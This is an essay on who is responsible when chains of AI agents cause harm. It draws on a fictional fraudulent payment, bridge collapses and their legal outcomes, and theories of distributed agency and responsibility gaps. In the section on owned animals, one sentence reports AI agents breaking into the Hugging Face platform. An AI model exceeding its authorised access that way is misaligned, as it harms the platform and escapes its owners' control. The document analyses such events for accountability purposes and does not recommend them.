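# Human responsibility for what distributed AI systems do

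## What does it mean for a system to act when no one in it decides?

Companies increasingly give work to AI agents, programs that receive a goal and carry out a series of steps towards it, often by calling programs run by other companies. When such a chain of programs causes harm, people in ethics, law and engineering disagree about who is responsible. Some argue that the people who designed, connected and authorised the programs remain responsible, much as engineers answer for a bridge that collapses. Others reply that in a long enough chain no person chose the outcome or could have foreseen it, so perhaps nobody is responsible for it. The disagreement concerns distributed systems, in which people, organisations and programs jointly produce outcomes without any one of them directing every step.

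Suppose a manager at a retailer instructs a purchasing agent from company X to cut the cost of cardboard packaging by a tenth. X's agent passes the task of finding a cheaper supplier to company Y's supplier-search agent. Y's agent finds the lowest quote from any firm with a valid registration number and calls company Z's payment agent to send a deposit. Z's agent pays any invoice that matches an order and is under £50,000, a limit the retailer accepted when it signed up. It sends the £40,000 deposit at two in the morning. The supplier is a shell company that a fraudster registered three weeks earlier, and the cardboard never arrives.

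Engineers at X, Y and Z go through the logs and find no malfunction. Each agent met its specification, and none of the specifications required a check that the supplier had ever sold a box. The fraudster did decide to commit the fraud and is to blame for it. But fraudsters are hard to find, and blaming this one doesn't settle what the retailer, X, Y and Z are responsible for, just as a thief's guilt doesn't settle whether the warehouse manager should have locked the door. No one at those four companies decided to pay a fake supplier, or even knew that this supplier existed. People would still say that "the system" paid a fraudster, as though something had acted.

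### Composite agency

Composite agency is purposeful action, real or apparent, by a whole whose parts did not individually choose the outcome. Whether it is real is disputed. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Bruno Latour made perhaps the best-known case that it is.

In the chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour starts from the American quarrel over whether guns kill people or people do, and rejects both slogans. In his example, an angry person who wants only to injure someone picks up a gun and now wants to kill. Neither the unarmed person nor the gun had that goal before. Latour calls the pair a composite agent, and he uses the word "actant" for any participant in an action, human or not. He then generalises: "Action is a property of associated entities." On this account, flying is an action of the whole airline, including its airports, ticket counters and crews, not of the aeroplane.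 Latour holds that purposeful action belongs to institutions, not to objects or people on their own.

The cardboard purchase fits this description fairly well. Nobody at the four companies had the goal of paying the cheapest registered firm whether or not it made anything. That goal arose when several narrower goals combined.

Latour concludes that the various actants must share responsibility for what they do together. This is hard to dispute if he means that every participant helped to produce the result. But if he means that the gun deserves some of the blame, his example doesn't support the claim, because it shows only that a tool changed what a person did, not that the tool could have done otherwise or could explain itself.

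Another of Latour's examples even helps people who want to trace outcomes back to human choices. Campus engineers install a speed bump to slow drivers down. Drivers brake to protect their suspension long after the engineers have left, yet Latour describes the bump as "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers". He calls this delegation, meaning that an absent person's action continues through an object. Z's £50,000 limit works in the same way. Someone at Z wrote the rule and someone at the retailer accepted it, and both were asleep when the money left.

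Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, apply this line of thought to AI in medicine. They use "co-agency" to mean that people and machines jointly produce responsible action. Their case, which condenses observations from research on sensors in child psychotherapy, concerns Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. He tries a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and gives him a gentle impulse when his stress rises. Noah's washing has become almost automatic, and the wristband may adjust its own thresholds as data accumulate, so the usual division between humans who act on freely chosen purposes and machines that follow fixed mechanisms describes neither of them well. His therapists depend on data processing that they barely understand and cannot control. Kropp and Renner infer that responsibility arises only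 in the relations between actors, human or digital, so nobody can attribute it to any of them separately. They also warn that each participant in such a network may assume that someone else, or some institution, will take responsibility.

Later in the article they concede that certain actors authorise the introduction of AI, and that "none of those actors is AI itself". They place the decisive moment in the organisation's decision to adopt the technology. This is hard to reconcile with their refusal to attribute responsibility to discrete actors, since a hospital board that approves a wristband is clearly a discrete actor. On a charitable reading, they mean only that no single participant is responsible for the whole outcome. That claim is plausible but much weaker, and it allows the manager and people at X, Y and Z each to be responsible for a part.

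### Five senses of "responsible"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, writers on computing frequently conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook the word's other meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguish causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Moral responsibility needs to be divided further into answerability and blameworthiness, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving criticism.

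Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the result. The manager's instruction, X's delegation, Y's registration check, Z's payment rule and the fraudster's shell company were together enough to produce the payment, and if any one had been missing, the others would not have been enough. So all of them were causes, including the three programs. The test does not rank the causes or establish fault.

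Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. Programs can have tasks, but duties belong to people and institutions because, according to Porter and colleagues, AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents. Porter and colleagues say a well-assigned role should be clearly stated, suit the context, be one the holder can actually perform, and not conflict with the holder's other tasks. In the cardboard purchase, nobody had the obvious role of making sure that the supplier was real. X's staff assumed that Y vetted suppliers, Y's staff thought vetting only required a registration number, and Z's staff assumed that anyone with a matching order had already checked. Nobodyneglected an assigned job, but that need not excuse anyone. Porter and colleagues also allow for failures to assign a duty that someone should have had, and failures to take the care that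 anyone owes to others.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's part in an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. It is fair to ask the manager why the retailer let a program spend up to £50,000 without a person's approval, and to ask X's product team why its agent accepts Y's results unexamined. Either may have a good answer. Porter and colleagues would demand reasons only for voluntary acts whose consequences the person could reasonably have foreseen. That condition is hard to apply in practice, because outsiders usually cannot tell what the manager knew until she has explained herself.

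A person is blameworthy if they deserve moral criticism for a choice they made with enough knowledge and control. These are the two usual conditions for blame, and they go back to Aristotle. A person meets the control condition, as Porter and colleagues state it, if they could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome. Someone under duress does not meet it. A person meets the knowledge condition if they did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues add that the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

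In the story so far, there may be nobody at the four companies who meets all of these conditions. But suppose a risk officer at Z had seen four deposits go to newly registered shell companies that spring, had the authority to delay payments to new firms, and left the rule alone because customers disliked delays. She still did not choose this payment or know about it, but she knew the kind of thing that would happen and could have stopped it. Most people would think her blameworthy for leaving the rule in place. The agents did the same things in both versions, so inspecting the agents alone could not reveal who was to blame.

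Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished. Negligence, the most common basis for liability in English-speaking legal systems, requires that someone owed the injured party a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lay within the scope of the duty. The retailer might also sue X for breach of contract. Other rules don't require the party who pays to be at fault. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong. A court could therefore make X pay even if every individual at X had behaved well. The three programs cannot be liable, because no legal system treats them as persons.

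### Many hands

Political theorists met the same difficulty in government long before AI agents. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson objected to hierarchical responsibility, which puts the burden on whoever is at the top, and to collective responsibility, which puts it on everyone together. He thought both distort the idea of responsibility, since neither depends on what a particular person did. He preferred personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly, and he examined the excuses that officials offer on both points.

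In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) returned to the problem and argued that it is less hopeless than it looks, for two reasons. First, investigators can describe the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm" of a huge oil spill, but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Second, an executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a certain team would skip a certain procedure, because some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. For the purchase, "who let a payment rule go live without a check on new suppliers?" is therefore a better question than "who caused the retailer's loss?" Nor can Z's risk officer plead that she had never heard of this particular shell company.

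Thompson discusses how the commission on the attacks of September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote sentences such as "information was not shared" in its report. As a result, a reader who wanted to redesign the agencies could not learn who had failed to share the information, and so could not tell which jobs needed to change. Thompson wanted names more to guide such changes than to punish people.

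Thompson admits that the harm can exceed the sum of individual shares of blame, even when investigators have assigned those shares fairly. If the same three agents served ten thousand retailers and each lost £40,000, the total would be £400 million, but the lapse behind it would still be one check that nobody wrote. His remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee the organisation's design, so that if it fails again everyone knows whose job it was to prevent that. This seems to require an authority that can appoint them. A government can appoint its own overseer, but X, Y and Z have no common superior, so it is unclear who would appoint someone to oversee the connections between them.

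Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, carried the problem over to computing in 1996, when she warned that accountability was eroding in societies that rely on computers. Many hands was the first of the four barriers she described, since teams and companies, and seldom lone programmers, produce most software. Her other barriers were these:

- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as an unavoidable feature of software, and so as nobody's fault. Y's engineers might call the shell company an edge case.
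- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine as if it were a moral actor. The retailer's press office might announce that "the AI approved the supplier".
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim the rights of owners and decline to answer for the damage their products do.

The last of these barriers is still relevant. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising an article by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh on AI supply chains, describes standard contracts in which providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim legal accountability for the results of its use. Many hands is the only one of Nissenbaum's barriers that raises the possibility that no one was responsible to begin with. The other three explain why people who are responsible escape having to answer.

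### The dispute in premises

The simplest argument that nobody is responsible runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person decided that it should come about.
2. No person at the retailer, X, Y or Z decided that the retailer should pay a fraudulent supplier.
3. Programs can be causes, but they cannot be responsible in any further sense.
4. So nobody at the four companies, and nothing that they run, is responsible for the payment except as a cause.

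Those who hold people responsible can accept that no one decided on the payment and that programs bear no blame, but they deny premise 1, with good reason. The premise would also excuse a drunk driver who never decided to hit anyone, and it would make the concept of negligence incoherent. It is false for answerability and liability, and the case of the risk officer suggests that it is false for blameworthiness too.

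A careful defender will therefore give it up and argue from control and knowledge instead.

5. A person is blameworthy for an outcome only if that person could have prevented it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
6. In some chains that run across several companies, no person meets both conditions.
7. So in those chains no person is blameworthy for the outcome.

According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe an "accountability horizon" in which developers of general-purpose models often cannot predict where others will use them, while the people closest to the harm frequently have no influence over the design. The people who can foresee a harm are then not the people who control the design. Andreas Matthias named this result the "responsibility gap" in 2004, and some philosophers have since offered formal proofs that responsibility can disappear in this way.

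Porter and colleagues write that responsibility for AI must trace back to people and institutions unless it can simply evaporate. Whether it can is the point in dispute, so the reply has to rest on facts about who could foresee and prevent what. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) grant that a failure of connected agents can look like "everyone's and no one's", but they argue that a system's apparent decisions always come from objectives, constraints and permissions that people chose. If so, somebody had control, though that person may not have been able to foresee the harm. To show foresight, the reply also needs Thompson's point that a competent person should expect familiar kinds of failure, such as payment to a fake supplier, without knowing the particular one. Defenders of the opposing claim must therefore deny premise 6. To deny it in general, and not just for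 this purchase, they must show that whenever agents from several companies jointly cause harm, at least one person who could have changed the arrangement could also have foreseen harm of that kind.

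## Why are engineers answerable for a bridge that does not choose to collapse?

People who hold companies and developers responsible for AI agents often compare those companies and developers to structural engineers. A bridge has no intentions, and no engineer intends it to fall, but when one falls, nobody concludes that no one is answerable. The argument below sets out this comparison, continuing the numbering of the premises above.

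8. Whoever builds or runs something dangerous has a duty to guard against the kinds of failure that they can reasonably foresee and have the power to prevent.
9. They have this duty whether or not the thing can choose, and whether or not any person chose the failure.
10. The people who build, connect and authorise AI agents can reasonably foresee some kinds of harm from them, and have the power to prevent those harms.
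11. So those people are answerable for harms of those kinds, even if nobody chose them.

The conclusion is about answerability, not blameworthiness. Structural failures can support premises 8 and 9, which are about dangerous things in general, but they can't establish premise 10, because the behavior of AI agents may be much harder to foresee than the failure of a bridge.

### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year. The walkways crossed the lobby at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other, and both hung from the roof on steel rods.

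In the original design, each rod ran in one piece from the roof through a beam under the fourth-floor walkway and then through a beam under the second-floor walkway. A nut on the rod held up each beam. The builders instead used two shorter rods in place of each long one. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam and held up the second-floor walkway.

Call the load that one walkway puts on one nut P. The parts then carried these loads:

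| Part | One continuous rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Upper rod, from roof to fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |
| Lower rod, from fourth floor to second floor | P | P |
| Nut under the second-floor beam | P | P |

With one rod, the weight of the lower walkway went up the rod and bypassed the upper beam. With two rods, it went into the upper beam first, so the connection between that beam and its nut had to hold both walkways. It is as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the upper one's ankles. The rope would carry the same weight as before, but the upper person's grip would have to hold twice as much. The load on the hotel's roof didn't change either, which may be why the new arrangement looked harmless.

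The crowd had not overloaded the Kansas City Hyatt Regency walkways when they collapsed. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the official inquiry, reports that under the loads designers had to assume, a second-floor connection would carry at most 20.3 kips (thousands of pounds of force) and a fourth-floor connection 40.7. On the evening of the collapse, the most heavily loaded fourth-floor connection was carrying about 21.4 kips, roughly half of what it should have been able to bear with a margin to spare. From television footage shot minutes earlier, the investigators estimated that 63 people were on the walkways.

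The Bureau concluded that the connection had only 31 per cent of the strength expected under the city's building code. The original design, with single rods, would have had about 60 per cent, so it also broke the code, although it would have held that evening. The connection was equally strong in both versions, but the percentage halved because the load it had to carry doubled. The Bureau found that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role, so the causes were decisions people made about the design.

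### Who approved the change

Havens Steel Company, which made the steelwork, proposed the two-rod arrangement because of problems fabricating the single rods. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E., approved it. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings. The contractor and the architect also put their review stamps on Havens's detailed drawings, which showed the two rods.

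According to the appeal judgment in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), several people came close to catching the mistake. A technician at G.C.E. asked Duncan about the change, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect asked whether it was safe, and Duncan said yes without doing the necessary calculations. Then the atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid G.C.E. to recheck the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

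The firms had also misunderstood each other in a way that the engineers at X, Y and Z would recognise. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections. But his drawings looked finished, so Havens assumed Duncan had already done it, and nobody worked out whether the connections were strong enough.

Missouri's licensing board revoked the engineering certificates of Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E., and all three appealed. They argued that engineers customarily let steel fabricators design connections and may rely on them to do it properly. Gillum had testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for their drawings. He was using the control condition as a defence, and a manager at X could do the same when asked to answer for Y's agent.

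The court upheld the revocations. It reversed only one finding, against Gillum, because the complaint had not charged him with that misconduct. Much of its reasoning rested on a Missouri statute that makes an engineer who seals any plans responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaims particular documents in writing. Gillum had disclaimed nothing. The court called this duty non-delegable, meaning an engineer can hand over the work but not the responsibility for it. It also held that custom was no defence, because a custom cannot override a statute.

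The court also didn't have to decide which lapse caused the collapse. Smith accepted that any one of them might have been harmless alone, since a proper review of Havens's drawings could have caught the errors in Duncan's. He judged the engineers' conduct as a whole. He also held that they could be disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had breached their duty by the time the unsafe design went into the building. The court could therefore ask whether each engineer had done his own job, which avoids much of the problem of many hands.

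The case is only a partial model. It concerned the licences of people whom a statute had already singled out. The statute exempted employees of steel fabricators from licensing, so the board could not discipline Havens's staff for proposing the change. Duncan met both conditions for blame, because he knew about the new arrangement and could have refused it. The commission that heard the evidence found "conscious indifference to a professional duty". Gillum's position is less straightforward. He answered partly for Duncan's failures under a rule that does not require fault, but the court also found him grossly negligent in his own right. The judgment shows that the involvement of many people is a poor excuse for someone who had knowledge and control, but it does not settle who, if anyone, is responsible when nobody had both.

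### Two collapses with longer chains

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six road workers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the causes of such accidents but not legal liability, adopted its findings in November 2025 and released the full report the following month.

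The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the accident to a small label on a signal wire that kept the wire from going all the way into its terminal. The wire came loose, a circuit breaker opened, and the ship's lights and pumps lost power. The main engine was set to shut down when cooling water pressure fell, so the ship also lost propulsion. Two generators soon stopped too, because their fuel came from a pump meant for flushing pipes, which did not restart by itself after a power cut. The same weakness had caused a blackout in port the day before.

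Different people made each of these arrangements, and some of them broke no rule. The engine's shutdown setting met the standards in force when the shipyard built it. The crew left certain breakers in manual mode, which lengthened the first blackout from about 10 seconds to 58, but no regulation or company guidance told them to do otherwise. The NTSB was more critical of Synergy, the ship's operator, which had failed to stop its crews from using the flushing pump in this way.

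The investigators also criticised the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority. The national association of highway officials had recommended in 1991 and again in 2009 that owners assess how vulnerable their bridges were to ships. The Authority never did this for the Key Bridge. The NTSB found that an assessment would have shown the risk of a catastrophic collapse to be almost 30 times the association's threshold. The official statement of probable cause, which gCaptain quoted, begins with the loose wire, then lists the lack of protection against ships and the failure to warn the road workers as contributing factors. Police had stopped the traffic in time, but nobody told the workers to leave the bridge.

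The Authority rejects this. In a statement reported by CBS News, it called the collapse the "sole fault of the Dali" and of its owners and operators, and said the bridge had complied with its federal permits. But to be answerable, the Authority only needed to foresee that a large ship might one day lose control near a pier, which is the event that the recommended assessment was about. It didn't need to foresee a badly placed label inside the switchboard of a ship from Singapore, which nobody in Maryland could have done. The Authority didn't know how great the risk was because it had not done the calculation, and its ignorance is a weak excuse because it had both the means and a reason to find out.

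The Authority's best defence is that the assessment was only recommended, and that the NTSB thought many other bridge owners were probably unaware of their own risks too. Common practice makes the omission easier to understand. The Missouri court gave common practice no weight, but it had a statute to rely on.

If the prosecutors are right, some people in Genoa had much more specific warnings. The Morandi bridge, a motorway viaduct built in 1967, collapsed in a storm on 14 August 2018, and 43 people died. On 16 July 2026, after a four-year trial, a court convicted 32 of the 57 defendants. Avvenire's *Ponte Morandi, 12 anni all'ex-ad di Autostrade Castellucci* (2026) lists the main sentences. Giovanni Castellucci, the former chief executive of the motorway operator, received 12 years, and its former head of maintenance received 11. The former chief executive of Spea, the operator's maintenance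 subsidiary, received five and a half years, and the ministry official who had supervised motorway concessions received five. The two companies were no longer defendants because they had reached a plea agreement to pay about 30 million euros, according to Xinhua's *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years over Morandi bridge* (2026).

The prosecutors argued that managers had repeatedly delayed maintenance and ignored warning signs. The defence blamed a flaw in the original design, involving a cable encased in concrete, as the Greek outlet Dnews reported in *Ιταλία*. Both could be true, since even if a flaw from the 1960s brought the bridge down, the people running it decades later may have had good reason to look for it.

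It is not yet known which of these the court accepted. These are first-instance verdicts, and the judges have until 12 January 2027 to publish their reasons, according to l'Adige's *Ponte Morandi, a gennaio 2027 il deposito delle motivazioni della sentenza*. The court cleared the remaining 25 defendants or dismissed their cases, so working for one of these organisations was not enough for a conviction. The most senior people convicted had operated, maintained or supervised the bridge, not designed it. So in the court's view, responsibility for a structure extends to people who could inspect, repair or close it long after the designers had finished.

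### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Premise 8 refers to kinds of failure, following Thompson. Similarly, liability for negligence generally requires that someone could have foreseen that type of harm, but not exactly how it would come about.

This makes it hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm. Every harm is foreseeable if "something will go wrong" is specific enough, and none is if the description has to include the name of the shell company and the hour of the payment. Someone who wants to assign or escape responsibility can therefore do so by choosing the description.

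A reasonable test of whether someone could foresee a harm is whether they could describe it specifically enough to choose a precaution. "A large ship may hit a pier" suggests barriers around the piers. "An agent may pay a supplier that doesn't exist" suggests a check on new suppliers, or a delay before the first large payment. "An agent may do something harmful" suggests no precaution, except perhaps not using agents. If a person could foresee harm only in terms that vague, that should not count against them, unless the possible harm was so bad that they should not have gone ahead.

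By this test, premise 10 is true of the cardboard purchase, since payment fraud is an old problem with familiar remedies. How often it is true of AI agents in general depends partly on how they differ from bridges.

### How AI agents differ from bridges

Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, while nobody can calculate what a language model will do with every request. But engineers also work with some parts whose behaviour they can't calculate, and they are then supposed to test the part or choose another. The standard steel manual did not include the Hyatt's connection, for example, and the National Bureau of Standards concluded that without tests or a validated model, nobody could be reasonably certain how much it would bear. The Bureau's investigators had to build copies and load them until they failed.

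Engineers, however, can learn more from testing than AI developers can. A beam that has held ten tonnes will normally hold five, so one test covers every smaller load, and the engineer can add a margin of safety by making the beam thicker. Requests to an AI agent can't be ranked by difficulty in the same way. An agent may handle a thousand difficult invoices correctly and then fail on one that looks easier, and there is no obvious way to add a similar margin of safety. Developers can limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, but that does not let them predict how it will use the permissions it has.

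Bridges change as their steel corrodes and their concrete cracks, which is why the Genoa trial was about maintenance. Inspectors know roughly what corrosion looks like and where to find it. Unlike a bridge, a program that adapts to its users may change in ways that nobody knows to check for.

Unlike a bridge, an AI agent also takes instructions. Its behaviour depends on its user's request, the documents it reads and messages from other agents, so people the developer has never met can change what it does. This means more people contribute to the outcome, and it is harder for each of them to foresee.

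Finally, structural engineers need a licence, and software developers generally don't. Nobody at X, Y or Z put a professional seal on the cardboard purchase. Gillum's argument that he had no authority over Havens's staff would have been considerably stronger without the Missouri statute. But this difference comes from the law rather than the machines, and a legislature could remove it. It may show that nobody has been given the job of answering for a chain of agents, but it doesn't show that the job is impossible.

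### Learning machines

The problem of prediction is the most serious of these, and Matthias based his argument for a responsibility gap on it. His argument can be set out in five steps.

12. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
13. With ordinary machines someone usually meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and answers for it if it departs from the specification. If it behaves as specified, the operator who chose to use it answers for the result.
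14. A learning machine acts on rules that it has formed from its own experience. Its programmers did not write those rules and often cannot read them, and the rules may go on changing after the machine is in use.
15. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what a learning machine will do.
16. So neither of them is responsible for what it does, and since the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is.

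Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility no longer cover them.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) gives an example of how a robot might injure someone without anyone being careless. David manages a well-run care home where robots help residents stand up. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped develop the robots, which adapt their speed and pressure to each resident. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. No one can discover why, but the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench Tom's shoulders and wrists.

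Step 12 requires more foresight than the engineering cases do. The Maryland Transportation Authority could not have predicted the *Dali*'s blackout, but it could have known that ships hit bridges. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that a lawnmower would matter, but the robot's developers could have foreseen that a machine which adapts its own force might one day use too much. They could have fitted a mechanical limit, which would work whatever the cause. How much this helps depends on the details, since a robot strong enough to lift Tom may also be strong enough to injure him.

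Matthias's step 14 also fits some current systems better than others. Most agents built on language models don't change their underlying model while they work, although they may keep notes from one task to the next. Their developers can at least test the version they release. These agents are hard to predict because their instructions and surroundings vary so much. The argument can still hold, because step 15 requires that nobody can predict the behaviour, whatever the reason.

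### Choosing to use something unpredictable

The usual reply to Matthias is that people choose to deploy a machine they know is unpredictable. A drunk driver can't control the car, but he could have chosen not to drink. Porter develops a version of this reply, arguing that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for what it does, even though they have temporarily given up control and knowledge of the details. This applies to David, who put the robots to work, and to the people who designed and approved them.

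Porter distinguishes two senses of "responsible". A harm is attributable to someone if it gives a proper basis for judging that person morally, and the decision to delegate is enough for this. The person is also blameworthy if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk it imposed on others. This last condition is fairly strict, since a company that tested its agent thoroughly could still be to blame for exposing people to danger for something trivial.

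The reply refutes the claim that nobody has anything to answer for. David and the developers can explain why they used adaptive robots, what they did to make them safe and why they thought the risk worth taking. But in at least three situations, the reply does not establish everything Matthias's opponents want.

Suppose the explanation is good because the robots spared many residents pain, the risk was small, and everyone took proper care. On Porter's account, the injury is attributable to David and the developers, but none of them is blameworthy for it. Matthias could say that his gap remains, at least for blame. His opponents could answer that there is no gap, since nobody should be blamed for a careful and justified risk that turned out badly. That answer seems right to most people when the victim is one patient and the treatment was worthwhile. It is harder to accept if the harm is enormous,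 or if the people who took the risk kept the benefits while strangers suffered the harm.

The reply also assumes that the person who deployed the machine knew it was unpredictable. Someone who buys an agent because they were promised it was reliable has not knowingly chosen the risk, so much of the responsibility moves to whoever made the promise. An employee whose firm orders her to use the agent may have had little choice.

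The most important case for distributed systems is one like the cardboard purchase, where nobody decided to deploy the whole system. Each company might fairly say that its own agent was predictable enough and that the combination caused the trouble. Porter's reply traces responsibility back to decisions to delegate, and here there were several, but none was a decision to run that combination. The reply therefore covers the outcome only if someone also ought to have considered how the agents would work together. In Kansas City, the law had given that job to the engineer who sealed the plans, but nobody has it among X, Y and Z.

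### Owned animals

If AI agents are too unpredictable to compare to bridges, animals may be a better comparison. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, have proposed what they call a canine agentic framework. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that they modelled it on medieval English law, which treated ordinary dogs, dangerous owned animals, foxes and wolves differently. The framework sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

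Low-risk systems with a clear owner, such as MyCity, are Pomeranians. MyCity, a New York City chatbot, told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. No one at City Hall had written those answers, but the city would still have to correct them and compensate anyone they harmed. High-risk systems with an owner, such as a program that helps to decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first, are pit bulls. They need closer regulation, and the hospital or manufacturer can be liable. A freely copied model that thousands of developers have modified is a fox, because it is not very dangerous but has no single owner to answer for it. Wolves are systems that are both dangerous and ownerless, such as a future network of agents that earn money and create more agents.

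The comparison with dogs avoids Matthias's main difficulty, because a dog learns, takes instructions and does things its owner didn't expect, yet the law has never excused owners for that reason. Under the traditional rule in English-speaking countries, an owner who knew that a dog was inclined to bite was liable for its next bite, without any proof of carelessness. The owner didn't need to know when or whom it would bite. Liability therefore depended on foreseeing a kind of harm, as in the bridge cases, even though nobody could calculate what the dog would do.

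On the other hand, the comparison directs attention to owners and away from makers. Developers decide a great deal about how an agent behaves before any customer sees it, whereas nobody designs a dog's temperament in detail or sells the same dog to ten thousand households, so structural engineering is the better guide to those decisions. Agents can also call on other people's agents to finish a job, which dogs don't do, so the framework gives little guidance on harm that arises between agents with different owners. All three agents in the cardboard purchase count as Pomeranians, or at worst pit bulls, but that doesn't settle how X, Y and Z should divide the loss.

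The wolves are the weakest part of the comparison. The magazine cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of this scenario. But those agents had a known owner, just as a dog that slips its lead still belongs to someone. If the law treated losing control of an agent as never having owned it, companies could escape responsibility by supervising their agents badly.

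Weinstock suggests treating agents that nobody can trace to a person somewhat like corporations, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims. The victims would be paid, but there would still be nobody to explain the harm. He would also like high-risk agents to carry digital "dog tags" recording their owner, permissions and authority, so that fewer of them become untraceable.

A dog tag and Gillum's seal both let an injured person find out whom to ask. But the seal also committed Gillum to the soundness of the whole project, including drawings other people had made. If Z's payment agent had worn a tag, the retailer would have known at once that it belonged to Z, but the tag would not have made it anyone's job to check whether the supplier was real.

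## Which human choices shape what a system of many agents does?

Nobody at X, Y or Z had the job of checking that the cardboard supplier was real. But people at all three companies made choices that affected how likely their agents were to pay a fake one. Some were design choices about what an agent should pursue, how to train it, how to connect it to other agents and what to record. Others were about incentives, meaning the results that training, managers and markets reward. The rest were about permissions, such as how much money an agent could spend. Premise 10, that people can foresee and prevent some kinds of harm from AI agents, is true only if the people who made such choices knew enough at the time to do this.

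None of these choices fixes what an agent will do on a particular night. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) uses dice to explain why that need not excuse anyone. A manufacturer who makes a die that can only land one way has chosen the result of every roll, while one who makes a fair die has chosen only the odds. Suppose that rolling five sixes in a row would injure someone. The chance is only about 0.01 per cent, but if a million customers each roll five times, about 130 will get hurt. The manufacturer can't know which ones, but he can know roughly how many, and he can warn them or make a different die.

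Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developers shaped by training it. The comparison overstates what developers know, because they have to estimate the odds by testing, whereas a dice manufacturer can calculate them.

### Design

Designers choose an agent's objective, and they often have to use something measurable in place of what they want. One of Hilbert's examples is a program that helped American health systems decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but they measured need by past healthcare costs. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Nobody intended this, but whoever chose the measure could have compared it with patients' actual health before putting the program to use.

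Y's team made a similar choice when it told its agent to find the lowest quote. A firm that never intends to deliver cardboard has no costs, so it can always undercut honest suppliers. The objective therefore made the agent more likely to pick a fraudster than if it had picked a registered firm at random. It did not make picking this particular fraudster inevitable, and on most days no fraudster was bidding.

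Training also affects how likely harm is. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark of how well OpenAI's models resist emotional grooming and manipulation, on which GPT-4o scored 8 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 77 per cent. He concludes that such scores reflect business choices and not technical limits. The rise supports him, since it shows that OpenAI could build a much safer model. The fall is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have accepted it in exchange for something else or may not have noticed it. Either way, the company should be able to explain the fall, because it could have tested for it.

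The designers of a multi-agent system decide how its agents pass work to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company's assistant program for a flight to Sydney. The assistant forwards the request to a booking agent as ordinary prose and leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the designers had made the assistant fill in a form, the booking agent would have found the blanks and asked for the missing details.

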